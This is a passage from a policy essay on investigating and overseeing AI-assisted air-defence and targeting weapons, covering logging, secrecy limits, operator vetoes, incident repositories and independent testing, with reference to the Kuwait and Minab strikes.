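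Outside investigators should have the power to open a case themselves, for instance when a family or a group such as Airwars sends them credible evidence. If they need the army's permission, the army can refuse the cases that matter most. A large war can produce thousands of complaints, so investigators would have to filter them. A reasonable threshold might be a named victim plus evidence that the weapon was active nearby.

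### Secrecy, speed and frightened soldiers

Commanders have good reasons to protect a log. An enemy could plan an attack more easily if he knew which sectors were closed, that the battery needs 8 seconds to classify a drone, or that nobody can veto a shot at anything faster than about 111 m/s. Most of what a family needs is less sensitive. They need to know whether the operator pressed stop, whether the gun stopped and who had set the limits.

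The army can delay releasing the remaining sensitive material until it has replaced the software or changed its tactics, and let cleared reviewers read everything in the meantime. The delay should end after a fixed period, perhaps five years, unless someone outside the army extends it for a stated reason. Without that limit, the army can always claim that some detail is still useful to an enemy. Cleared reviewers often come from the same profession as the people they review, and the public can't check their conclusions. Publishing the hash of each file they read would at least let a later court check that the army gave it the same version.

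The Kuwait inquiry shows that the Army can share findings about a recent attack during a war. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that a general briefed at least three bereaved families in person, one for about three hours, and that CBS reporters reviewed a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages. The relatives who spoke to CBS were still frustrated, but they had findings to dispute. The Pentagon has published nothing comparable for the families in Minab.

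A second objection is that keeping records slows operations. Automatic recording takes no time from the operator, and copying a day's events after an accident takes a few minutes at most. Taking the gun out of service for inspection is more disruptive, so an army that wants to investigate properly needs a spare gun or a neighbouring battery that can cover the gap. Reviewing targets before an attack takes far longer than logging them, but logging does not cause that delay.

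Soldiers may also become too cautious if they expect lawyers to study every button press. An operator may let a doubtful shot go ahead for fear of being punished for a wrong veto, or veto shots at real threats to avoid killing a civilian. Either mistake can lead to deaths. The army can measure the problem by comparing veto rates in exercises before and after it tells crews how it will use the log, and it should expect some change at first.

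Holding two separate inquiries would help. After a serious crash, the US Air Force conducts a safety investigation that keeps witnesses' statements confidential so that people will speak frankly, and a separate one whose findings it can publish. The Kuwait inquiry aimed to establish the facts and not to look for wrongdoing, which an official said would have required a different approach. The fact that it recommended no disciplinary action is therefore weak evidence that nobody was at fault. The battery's operators should be able to report mistakes without punishment, but the log should remain available to prosecutors. This protection should not cover deliberate killing or the destruction of records.

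Crews also have a reason to want the recorder working, because the shift receipts described earlier would let an operator prove that she pressed her veto.

### Learning from many incidents

One battery may see a rare fault once in five years and treat it as an oddity. An army with 50 batteries would see it about ten times a year, if someone combined the reports. An incident repository, a shared database of accidents and near misses, would do this. The comprehensive records of alleged law-of-war violations that the GAO recommended would be a start, but most faults in an AI system break no law and would never appear in them. A useful repository would also include vetoes of mislabelled targets, failed attempts to stop the system and gaps in recording, along with the operating mode and software version.

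Allied armies that buy the same battery could share entries about its faults without revealing where they used it. Manufacturers will worry that competitors or opponents in court will exploit the reports, and armies will worry about spies, so the repository could release patterns widely and individual entries only to cleared users. Report counts need careful interpretation, because a unit that reports 40 near misses may be more honest than one that reports two. If commanders rank units by the number of reports, units will soon submit fewer of them.

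Collecting reports is not enough if nobody consults them before a strike. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them, but in a system that did not feed the targeting database. Each serious entry should open a task with a named owner and a deadline, and software that proposes targets should check for open entries about the same place or fault.

Weapons also have to be tested before an incident. To judge whether the operator should have stopped the weapon, an investigator needs to know how often the stop control fails and how long crews take to react. If nobody measured this beforehand, she has to measure it after the strike, perhaps on a weapon the manufacturer has since modified, while both sides argue about whether it still behaves as it did then.

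The Pentagon's operational test office produces independent results of this kind, but the department has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The armed services' own tests are less independent, because the services want the weapons and their testers answer to the same leaders as the people buying them. Supporters of the cut can argue that the services' tests are already in place and that a second round delays equipment soldiers need. The administration does not lack money, since it is asking for $1.5 trillion. Congress had not settled the matter by early December.
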